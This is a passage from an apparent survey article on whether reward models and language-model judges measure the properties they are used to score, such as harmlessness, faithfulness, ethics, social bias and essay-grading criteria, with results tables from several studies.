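where r(t) is the reward for text t, f(t) is 1 if the text has feature f and 0 otherwise, and α is a separate constant for each pair of texts, which absorbs the effect of the prompt. The coefficient β_f is what they call the feature imprint. It is the number of points by which texts with the feature outscore texts without it when the other features are equal.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second. So the first model, which was trained without harmlessness labels, gave harmful text somewhat higher scores, a milder version of the reversal in the helpfulness models. In the second model, which was trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness had one of the largest imprints, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This supports the earlier impression that the OpenAssistant model partly measures harmlessness. However, these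 are associations between rewards and another model's labels, and harmless texts may differ from harmful ones in ways that the 19 features don't cover.

Revel and colleagues also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people rejected. The extra training reduced it from 43% to 26%, but the reward model went from right to wrong on 8% of all pairs. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of the pairs. It agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time where the reward model was wrong both before and after the extra training, compared with 86% where the reward model was right both times. Some of the remaining 26% is probably due to noise in the human choices, though GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also be making the same mistakes.

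#### Larger models

In *RMB*, an older benchmark that covers a wider range of evaluators, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models and language-model judges on helpfulness and harmlessness, using labels from GPT-4. They ranked the top ten on each property, found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings, and concluded that it is hard for a reward model to be good at both.

I would not put much weight on that number, because the ten models were selected for a high combined score. A model that is weak on helpfulness makes that list only if it is strong on harmlessness, so a negative correlation can appear among the ten even if the two abilities are positively correlated overall. Across all 19 models, the published scores give a rank correlation of about +0.67, meaning that models that were better at evaluating one were mostly better at evaluating the other.

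When Zhou and colleagues had 19 evaluators choose between two responses, all of them scored above 50% on harmlessness, and the lowest scored 54.5%. Even Eurus-RM-7B, which its developers had trained for reasoning tasks, reached 69.3%. None came close to the total reversal seen in the small helpfulness models. These tests are less one-sided than a choice between refusing and complying, because some pairs contain two harmless responses, one of which handles the request better.

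A recent test suggests that reversals can persist in narrower areas. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined the eight-billion-parameter reward model released with Tulu 3, an open family of language models. The paper focuses on faithfulness to a source, which differs from helpfulness and harmlessness and can conflict with both. If a document claims that a vaccine causes autism and the user asks what the document says, a faithful summary reports the claim, while an unfaithful one might state the opposite without noting the change.

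They wrote a faithful and an unfaithful response to each of 940 documents in two formats, which gave 1,880 pairs, and used fixed templates to keep length and fluency the same within a pair. With chance at 50%, the reward model gave the faithful response the higher score at these rates:

| Kind of document | Pairs | Faithful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Political, historical and other subjective claims | 612 | 97.4% |
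| All safety topics | 772 | 78.6% |
| Health and safety misinformation (part of the row above) | 104 | 50.0% |
| False statements of ordinary fact | 104 | 23.1% |

The Tulu 3 model usually favours faithfulness when all the pairs are taken together, so someone who checked only that result might adopt it as a faithfulness score. On false statements of fact, it would then be wrong more than three quarters of the time, presumably because it rewards the true statement over the accurate report of a false one. This is sensible behaviour for a general reward model, but it creates a construct mismatch when the model is used to measure faithfulness.

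The result depends on how the pairs are made. In a second version, Zahraei and colleagues replaced the templates with real outputs from language models, and the scores of faithful and unfaithful responses on safety topics no longer differed significantly (−0.07 points on average, p = 0.49). They think the real unfaithful responses were fluent, well-organised corrections that earned points for quality. When they scored outputs from successive stages of training, the unfaithful responses scored higher on safety topics at every stage, and the difference was significant at all eight stages for one model and at four of ten for another. The evidence is too mixed to show that the reward model prefers unfaithful responses on safety topics, and they do not claim that it does. But a user who wants to score real outputs should probably trust the template results less, because real outputs vary in fluency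 and the templates do not.

### Whether named sub-scores solve the problem

Replacing one score that mixes several properties with separate named scores does not guarantee that each score measures the property it is named for. Tanwar and Atanasova trained specialist reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each on labels that matched its name, and both had good accuracy on held-out choices. Yet the harmlessness model ranked the refusal first in 94% of the cases where the prompt was harmless. The name describes what people were asked to judge, but the model may have learned something simpler that usually agreed with their judgments.

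ArmoRM, one of the more popular public reward models, computes 19 named scores, each from its own output or "head", and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. In an informal audit on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the helpfulness head agreed with people's choices 43% of the time and the verbosity head 39%, both below chance. HH-RLHF includes choices about harmlessness, and a good helpfulness score ought to disagree with many of those, so the 43% doesn't necessarily mean that the head measures helpfulness badly.

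The audit's last, fairer test used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. The responses in each pair differed clearly in one quality and little in the others. The verbosity head now ranked 95% of its pairs correctly, and the complexity head 86%, though on only 35 pairs. The heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence ranked 65% to 67% correctly. ArmoRM's verbosity and complexity scores seem to measure those qualities, but it is much less certain that the other three scores measure theirs, which users are more likely to care about.

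The helpfulness and correctness heads also correlated 0.94 with each other. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, whether that is a failure depends on how strongly people's own ratings of the two correlate, since correct answers usually are more helpful. Either way, reporting both scores gives readers little more information than reporting one. The audit also reports figures for safety, but several of its head names, such as "engagement", do not match the developers' list, so its figures can't show whether ArmoRM's safety score measures safety.

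## Tests of reward models as graders of ethics and social bias

People disagree more about ethics than about helpfulness, so anyone who uses a score to measure ethics has to decide whose judgments it should match. By 2021, before InstructGPT, researchers were reusing models trained on moral judgments, and they immediately faced this problem.

### A moral classifier in text adventures

ETHICS is a dataset of short written scenarios that people labelled under five headings: commonsense morality, justice, deontology (duties), virtue and utilitarianism. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a classifier trained on the commonsense part as an "artificial conscience" for an agent that played 25 text adventure games. The classifier scored game commands turned into sentences ("I", the command, a full stop), and the score determined what the agent could do.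 It had been trained on the written scenarios, so both the input and the use of its score were new.

The agent estimated the value Q(c, a) of taking action a in situation c. The team replaced this with

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ],

where f(a) is the classifier's immorality score and the bracketed term is 1 if that score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. They set γ to 10, which in effect banned every action above the threshold. The score depends on the action alone, so hitting a man counts the same whether or not he attacked first.

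The validation was unusually thorough. Annotators spent six months marking morally relevant events in over 400,000 lines of the games' source code, so each game could report what harm the agent actually did. The team used these annotations to set the threshold but not to train the classifier, which makes them a largely independent check. They also ran an agent whose conscience read the annotations directly:

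| Agent's conscience | Harm to others per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| ETHICS classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The annotations themselves | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier cut harm by 39% (the paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table), about two fifths of the reduction a perfect conscience achieved. Two of the 25 games produced about half of the classifier's reduction. The last row is the most useful part of the design because it shows that the steering method worked and that most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes. Other checks also found that the classifier made mistakes. It got 63.4% of a hard set of commonsense questions right, and a randomly chosen immoral game action outscored a randomly chosen other action 72.5% of the time.

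Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a model trained on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, which estimates how pleasant a situation is. It was worse at detecting immoral actions (59.4% on the same comparison), and its agent did more harm overall (2.44 per episode). But that agent did less of the most serious harm, such as killing (0.040 against 0.054), so the better evaluator depended on which harms the user cared about.

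The annotations themselves were checked less thoroughly. Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios from three games and agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree of harm 95% of the time. Both worked from the same list of examples, which ranks killing a person as worse than theft and theft as worse than lying. Their agreement therefore shows that people can apply the list reliably, but it isn't evidence that the list is right.

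### The dispute over Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It gave the expected judgment on 92.8% of unseen examples from the same collection, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Its developers call it descriptive, meaning it predicts how people would judge a situation.

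Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected first to the labels. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", which is medical advice, and its output for drinking coffee as a Mormon is "you shouldn't", which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues' own examples are similarly mixed, with throwing a metal ball labeled "dangerous" and throwing a meatball labeled "rude". Treating all of these as moral judgments introduces a good deal of variance unrelated to morality, though more careful labels could remove it.

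Talat and colleagues argue that averaging moral opinions only produces the prevailing opinion, so collecting more labels would not answer their objection. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox lands near the truth because the ox has a weight, but they consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in parts of Europe. They add that a model that outputs moral verdicts is prescriptive, whatever its developers call it, because a moral judgment is a claim about what ought to be done.

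The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what Delphi measures. Talat and colleagues accept that a good model of this kind could approximate a poll of the people who supplied its data, and the 92.8% figure is good evidence that Delphi approximates such a poll. Concluding from its output that an action is wrong requires a separate argument for deferring to those people, many of whom were white Americans labelling material from Reddit.

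This matters because follow-up work listed by Jiang and colleagues has used Delphi to steer game-playing agents towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue. In those roles Delphi's output helps determine what a system does, so "descriptive" is no longer an adequate word for how it is used.

### Turning moral datasets into preference pairs

Reward models trained on general preferences are now candidates for the same job. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, five of them in depth, on safety, moral norms, ethical reasoning and social bias. Most of the datasets were not in the form that reward models need, so they converted each one into pairs of responses to a shared prompt:

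| Dataset | Pairs | What the model compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gretel | 1,183 | A safe and an unsafe response to a risky prompt |
| Moral Stories | 1,000 | Two ways of acting on one intention, each with its consequence; one breaks a social norm |
| ETHICS | 24,920 | Scenarios, statements or traits, one of which fits the label "acceptable", "reasonable" or similar |
| StereoSet | 2,123 in each of two sets | A stereotypical sentence against an anti-stereotypical one, or against an irrelevant one |
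| WinoGender | 240 in each of three sets | The same sentence with "he", "she" or "they" |

Moral Stories, Gretel and ETHICS have right answers, so accuracy is a meaningful score for them, and chance is 0.5. The other two measure only which kind of answer a model favors.

| Model | RewardBench | Safety (Gretel) | Moral norms | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.703 |
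| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 0.922 | 0.913 | 0.718 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 0.848 | 0.898 | 0.738 |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 0.879 | 0.880 | 0.751 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 0.840 | 0.951 | 0.721 |

All five reward models did much better than chance, but none was best on all three tests. Eurus-RM-7B came first on moral norms and last on safety, while InternLM2-7B came first on ETHICS and last on moral norms. The model with the highest RewardBench score didn't lead on any of the three. Someone who chose an ethics grader by its safety accuracy or RewardBench rank would not have chosen the best one.

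The high scores on moral norms may be partly due to how the stories end. Ghazaryan and Dönmez left the norm out of the prompt, so the models had to recognise it unaided, but each response included the consequence as well as the action. In their example, a man can't find his toothbrush. In one response he buys a new one, and a coworker compliments his teeth. In the other he uses his partner's, and she throws him out. A model could get this right by giving happy endings higher scores, without recognising the norm. Scoring the actions without the consequences would distinguish the two explanations.

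### The same items under a different prompt

The ETHICS column averages very uneven results. The five models scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on virtue, deontology and justice, but only 0.42 to 0.56 on utilitarianism and 0.48 to 0.72 on commonsense morality. INF-ORM-70B, the largest of the five and the highest on RewardBench, scored below chance on both utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Much of this apparently serious construct mismatch came from the test itself.

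For commonsense morality, the prompt was always a question about whether "the following action" is morally acceptable, and the response was the scenario itself. The reward model therefore had to score a sentence about something the narrator did as if it answered a yes-or-no question, which neither scenario in a pair does. Another flaw was that 806 of the 1,560 pairs on the standard split joined unrelated stories, because only the short scenarios come in matched sets that differ in a morally relevant detail. The long ones, taken from Reddit, have no partners.

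Ghazaryan and Dönmez then paired the short items properly and tried a prompt that asked for a first-person description of a morally acceptable action. The scenario now worked as a response to the request. These are the accuracies on 954 matched pairs:

| Model | Original prompt | Instructed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 0.394 | 0.996 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.540 | 0.959 |
| Skywork-8B | 0.568 | 0.976 |
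| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.675 | 0.974 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.893 | 0.973 |

The model that did worst under the original prompt became the best. Its original result, 0.394, was well below chance, so the scores it gave were tracking something other than the moral difference between the scenarios. Rewording the prompt for utilitarianism also improved all five models' results on the standard split, from 0.42–0.59 to 0.69–0.79.

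A failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a reward model can't recognise a property. Before concluding that it can't, a researcher needs to phrase the prompt so that the right response is also the better answer. A failure that persists after this is stronger evidence. The failure on long Reddit stories did persist, with an acceptable story outscoring an unacceptable one only 55% to 66% of the time under both prompts. The choice of prompt also can't easily explain why the helpfulness models favoured compliance with dangerous requests, because their test used ordinary requests and replies, which is the format reward models are built for.

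High scores warrant the same suspicion. The instructed prompt names the criterion, so a model that only rewards doing what the user asked will rank the acceptable action first if it knows which action that is. This shows moral knowledge, but not that the model rewards moral behaviour when nobody mentions morality, which an ethics score for ordinary chatbot replies would need to measure. An obvious control is to ask for an unacceptable action instead. If the ranking reversed, the 0.996 would reflect instruction following.

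### Stereotypes that cancel out

On StereoSet, Skywork-8B looked almost neutral overall, preferring the anti-stereotypical sentence in 49% of pairs, because opposite leanings in different categories cancelled out. Its log-odds, converted to percentages, favoured the stereotypical sentence for gender (36%) and professions (42%) and the anti-stereotypical sentence for race (57%) and religion (60%). All five models favoured the stereotype for gender. Of the 16 purpose-built reward models in the wider pool, 12 did so significantly, and none significantly favoured the reverse.

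A model could avoid stereotypes by ignoring the context, so the comparison with irrelevant sentences serves as discriminant evidence. Four of the five models chose the coherent but stereotypical sentence over the irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which had looked best at avoiding stereotypes, chose the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs. When the prompt included an instruction to continue the text, however, it chose the irrelevant sentence in only about 13% of pairs, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypes became a slight preference for stereotypes.

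Two tests of gender bias also gave conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B was close to neutral between "he" and "she" on WinoGender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet, choosing them in about two thirds of pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez correctly conclude that a model can appear unbiased on one diagnostic and still be biased on another, but the two tests also measure slightly different things. A model that preferred "he" for half of the occupations and "she" for the other half would show no overall preference on WinoGender, even though that pattern could reflect occupational stereotypes. ArmoRM probably looked neutral simply because its scores hardly changed with the pronoun. The differences were about as small as the numerical noise from running the same inputs in different batches, and that noise alone changed between 2% and 20% of the WinoGender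 decisions.

### What a leaderboard score predicts

Of the 27 models, 24 had published RewardBench results. RewardBench score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on the three labelled datasets and −0.37 with avoidance of gender stereotypes.

The second figure is too weak to show that better reward models are more sexist. With 24 models the correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it seems to reflect a difference between two types of model. Eleven of the 24 are chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation, whose scores come from the probabilities they assign to text. They mostly rank lower on RewardBench and cluster near neutral on gender. Among the 13 purpose-built reward models, the correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes is +0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.80 drops to 0.48 (p = 0.10). A good RewardBench score is therefore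 little evidence of gender bias or of its absence.

For race, benchmark scores correlated positively with stereotype avoidance, at 0.56 overall and 0.73 among the purpose-built models. But the correlation disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others built on the same family of language model, and the family predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark did.

### Values inherited from the base model

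A reward model is trained from an existing language model, called its base. If both the base and the labels affect the scores, two reward models with different bases could score values differently even when trained on identical labels.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Across 54 versions of the prompt and two published word lists, the Llama models in the set of ten ranked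 words about agency (success, skills) higher than the Gemma models did, and words about communion (friends, relationships) lower. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

To trace the source, the team compared the base models directly. Any two language models π₁ and π₂ define a reward that would turn the first into the second:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)],

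where β is a scaling constant and c(x) is the familiar arbitrary constant for each prompt. On its own this ratio gives extreme values to junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability of the word under the two models. For the reward that turns a small Gemma into a small Llama, the top answer was "Freedom", and "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that they tried.

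They also trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. Two published reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model. More preference data therefore helps, but a user can't assume that it has overwritten what the reward model inherited from its base model.

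One-word answers are very different from the replies that reward models normally score. Christian and colleagues point to earlier results in which somewhat longer answers showed the same pattern, but these findings alone do not show that a Llama-based grader would prefer individualistic advice. They are still reason enough for a team that wants to rank chatbots by their values to repeat the ranking with a grader built on a different base model.

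### Telling the evaluator whose values to use

A reward model that favors certain values might still serve people with other values if it could follow a description of them. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with profiles of imaginary users. Each profile combines answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, with style preferences, such as warm or cold and long or short. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies that differed in values, style or both. Two reward models and four language-model judges then had to pick the reply that a given user would prefer, in 165,888 comparisons.

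With no profile, the model that later did best was right 42% of the time. With the full profile of around 200 statements about values, it was right about 75% of the time, and with only the relevant preferences, over 99%. The last figure is so high partly because the team kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly from the relevant preferences. The gap between the last two figures still suggests that the difficulty is finding the relevant preferences in a long profile, because the full profile contained the information needed to choose correctly.

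All six evaluators followed a user's preferred style more often than the user's values when the two pointed to different replies and the prompt gave neither priority. The average difference was 33 percentage points. The long list of values might have buried the four statements about style or been harder to use, so the team repeated the test with four statements of each. The evaluators still followed style more often.

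When given no profile, the evaluators leaned towards secular replies and, more moderately, towards self-expression over security. All six favoured replies that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. In the survey data behind the profiles, 29% of about 94,000 respondents fall into the secular, self-expressive group, while 41% fall into the opposite group. The evaluators' leanings may partly reflect how GPT-4o wrote the replies, since the "opposing" reply was sometimes just more neutral. But a user who reports such a score as "ethical quality" would be giving lower scores to replies that suit the largest group in the survey.

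### Consistent verdicts that bend to the user

A model can give consistent moral verdicts without tracking anything moral, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. This limits the use of consistency as a substitute for accuracy where people can't agree on the right answer. A consistency test can still rule a model out, because one that changes its moral verdict when someone swaps the order of the options is plainly not tracking anything moral.

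One study aimed to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. The model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from one of five ethical perspectives, then judged them itself in pairs, in both orders. The 156 dilemmas came from four classic books, and a logic solver had confirmed that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The judge was a reasonable measure of quality for arguments written by people. When it gave the same preference in both orders, it picked the argument that people had rated higher 78.5% of the time, but it left a third of the pairs unresolved.

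The off-label step was to treat argument quality as a route to moral judgment. These are the results on three outside benchmarks:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

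Order effects halved, but nothing else improved. The model had mainly learned a manner of speaking. It used "must" and "should" far more often and "because" less often under all five ethical perspectives. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question. They did not test this explanation directly, though it fits the results.

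The model is small and each version was trained only once, though two variants of the training produced the same split between consistency and judgment. Automated judges measured the rise in accepted framing, and a larger judge confirmed its direction but disagreed with the first on many individual replies. The other three measures needed no judge. The gain in consistency was also narrow. When the trained model went back to comparing other people's arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

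Including four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, improved consistency more than the training had. The examples cut order effects to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. With them, the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

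## Experiments on whether language-model judges score the criterion they are given

A reward model scores whatever its labelers had in mind, but a user can give a prompted judge a new criterion in a few sentences. If judges reliably scored the criterion in their instructions, using them to score properties they were not built to measure would usually be harmless, because a user who wanted to measure safety could describe safety in the prompt. Recent judges are close to reliable on some criteria and do badly on others.

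### A new criterion that worked

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether chatbots help researchers cheat. In one scenario, a user whose training run stopped five steps short of the planned 100 wants the chatbot to make up the missing results. Each of the 270 scenarios has five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, some more openly than others, and one asks for legitimate help. The team collected 21,600 responses from 16 models and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether each response helped or refused. Both judges are general models, and their only preparation was a prompt that named ten areas of research ethics and defined the labels.

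Three people labelled 997 of the responses using the same rubric. GPT-5.5 matched their majority label on 90.8% of the responses (kappa 0.857). Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5% of the 973 responses for which it returned a valid judgment (kappa 0.868). Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894, so the judges agreed with the majority label about as well as the people agreed with each other.

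These figures make agreement look better than it is, for both judges and people. The legitimate requests have their own pair of labels, which nobody can confuse with the labels for misconduct requests. This lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa. On the four misconduct versions alone, the published percentages imply a kappa of roughly 0.77 for GPT-5.5 and 0.81 between pairs of people. That is still good agreement on a criterion that neither judge was built to score.

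The pooled figure also hides one weak spot:

| Version of the request | GPT-5.5 and people | Opus 4.7 and people | Among the three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 0.616 | 0.594 | 0.618 |
| Overt | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| Covert | 0.545 | 0.527 | 0.657 |
| Most covert | 0.910 | 0.934 | 0.898 |

People also found responses to the covert version hard to judge, and all three annotators agreed on only 77% of them. The two judges agreed with each other on 92% of all the covert responses, but each matched the human majority on only about 77% of the sampled ones. The judges seem to apply a similar standard for what counts as helping, and it differs from people's. A team that checked GPT-5.5 only against Opus 4.7 would have found excellent agreement and missed this difference. The judges' disagreement with people also makes the benchmark's refusal rate for covert requests (45.4%) less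 certain than its rate for the most covert ones (28.3%), where judges and people almost always agreed.

### How much agreement depends on the criterion

Whether a response helps or refuses is probably easy to judge, because it is usually visible in the text. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on a much wider range of criteria, using JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-labelled items. Where the human annotators' instructions still existed, the models received the same ones, so both had the criterion in the same words.

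These are some of the kappas for GPT-4o, which had the highest average of the models tested:

| Dataset | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | Which response follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| QAGS | Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | Which response follows the instruction | 0.58 |
| Medical-safety | Safety in medical conversations | 0.01 |
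| DICES-990 | Safety of a chatbot conversation | −0.24 |

On QAGS, GPT-4o matched the group's judgments nearly as well as individual people did (0.74). The safety results are far worse, which Bavaresco and colleagues attribute partly to guardrails, since models often gave explanations or refusals instead of judgments. But the team replaced unusable answers with random labels, which pull kappa towards 0 and can't push it far below. On DICES-990, all six models that nearly always gave usable answers had negative kappas. Something systematic must have made them agree with people less often than chance would predict, perhaps a different idea of what is unsafe or a problem with the instructions. People hardly agreed among themselves on this dataset either (0.27), so even a very good judge would have scored low.

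The two LLMBar rows are better evidence of what a judge responds to, because they share a criterion and differ mainly in how attractive the wrong response looks. When the wrong response looked more attractive, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58, and that of Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, fell from 0.72 to 0.20. Much of Mixtral's success on ordinary pairs must therefore have come from preferring the response that looked better, which was usually also the one that followed the instruction.

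Asking the models to reason first, giving them worked examples and rewording the prompts did not reliably improve their agreement with human judgements. On graded scales, all the models agreed less with experts than with non-experts, which suggests that a judge reused in a specialised field may be less reliable. Bavaresco and colleagues propose that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, but they consider this explanation speculative.

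All of these judges are from 2024 or earlier. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including some of the strongest models available in April 2026. Two of their benchmarks measure different constructs. MT-Bench records which of two answers people preferred, while JudgeBench, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH, records which answer is correct. These are kappas for four of the judges:

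| Judge | MT-Bench (preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |

Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers, so results from 2024 don't show the limits of what judges can do. But their agreement with people's preferences has hardly changed, and it is a poor guide to how well they judge correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on preference and twentieth on correctness. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o are practically tied on preference, so a team that validated both on MT-Bench would have had no reason to pay for GPT-5.4, even though it is much better at judging correctness.

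Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement overstates how good judges are. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. At their stated chance rate of one third, raw agreement of 85% implies a kappa of about 0.78, whereas they report about 0.48. Their raw figure excludes the pairs that people called ties. If their kappas include those pairs, much of the gap reflects how judges handle ties.

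### Judges against purpose-built metrics

If a prompted judge scored a criterion as well as a metric trained for it, users would seldom need to collect labels for a new criterion. Gehrmann's two small cross-tests provide some evidence on whether one does.

One experiment used human labels of whether a summary is attributable to its source article, meaning that the article supports what the summary says. Gehrmann gave several language models the annotators' instructions and had them label 7,793 summaries in several languages. A metric trained on labels from the same collection correlated at 0.59 with the human labels, and no language-model judge exceeded 0.50. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both strong models in 2025, run with large reasoning budgets.

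The trained metric had learned from the same kind of labels it was tested on, so it could pick up the annotators' habits, an advantage that has little to do with understanding summaries. The judges gave the same label as people 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (73%). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label on 89% of the summaries, so here too the judges agreed more with each other than with people. The judges may share a mistake, or the human labels may be noisy, and this test can't distinguish the two. Gehrmann concludes only that it is unclear whether judges have caught up with trained metrics on this task.

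His other test used a benchmark for reward models in which an evaluator has to pick the translation that people rated higher. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, and compared it with the two best published results on the difficult pairs. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Evaluator | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
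|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

Gehrmann emphasises that the small, old metric did better than much larger models on translations out of English. This was true for Chinese, but for German the metric was a point behind Aya Expanse, and on translations into English it came last. The results still support his complaint that the benchmark's developers should have included a translation metric for comparison. They don't show that purpose-built metrics are generally better, and both language models are now old.

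### Whether judges keep criteria apart

Users often ask a judge for several scores at once, such as one for grammar and one for argument. If a halo effect pulls those scores together, they barely distinguish the qualities they are named for. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found that making the criteria more or less detailed hardly changed the scores, which gives some reason to suspect such an effect.

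Correlations between criteria don't prove a halo effect, because people who write grammatically tend to argue well too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of essay grading, found average correlations between criteria of 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges. Human scores for the same essays averaged 0.64, in the middle of that range.

Instead of building a matrix like Campbell and Fiske's, Sunkavalli used a method from educational testing that removes each essay's overall quality before looking for a halo effect. The audit's main material was 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five criteria worth 200 points each. Twelve judges scored every essay three times. The model behind the analysis is

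log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k,

where P_k is the probability that a judge gives score level k, θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ the effect of the particular scoring run, and τ_k the difficulty of getting from level k−1 to level k. The fitted model gives an expected score for each essay, judge and criterion, and the residual is the actual score minus the expected one.

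Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 on all five criteria. If the judge gives 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, it is distinguishing between the two criteria. If it gives 160 for everything, all five residuals (the actual scores minus the predicted ones) are positive. When that happens with many essays, the residuals correlate, and their average correlation is the measure of halo.

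The judges' average was 0.264. Sunkavalli applied the same calculation to pairs of trained human raters on two sets of American essays and got 0.148. The difference just passed the threshold of 0.10 that he had set before collecting data. But the judges had graded Portuguese essays on five criteria, while the human raters had graded English essays on different criteria, so the difference could have come from the essays or the rubrics.

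He therefore had 11 judges grade the American essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed everyone together:

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, and most showed less than both raters. This reverses the first result, but it isn't strong evidence that judges are better than people at separating criteria. The human raters' halo values were between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the judges, but rose to between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint analysis, although the scores they gave hadn't changed. A likely reason is that the estimate of an essay's quality depends more on the 11 judges than on the two people. A person who likes an essay more than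 the judges do gives it higher scores than expected on every trait, which the analysis counts as halo. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result, and he regards the question as unresolved.

In another of his experiments, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 of the Brazilian essays one criterion at a time, in separate calls, instead of giving all five scores in one answer. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. This comparison doesn't rely on people's scores, and because the essays were the same, a real connection between writing skills can't explain the drop. Random noise in the separate scores could explain some of it, since noise lowers any correlation. The audit also doesn't report whether the separate scores matched people's scores better. Asking for one criterion at a time still seems a sensible default, though it takes more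 calls.

### The same criterion with a different standard

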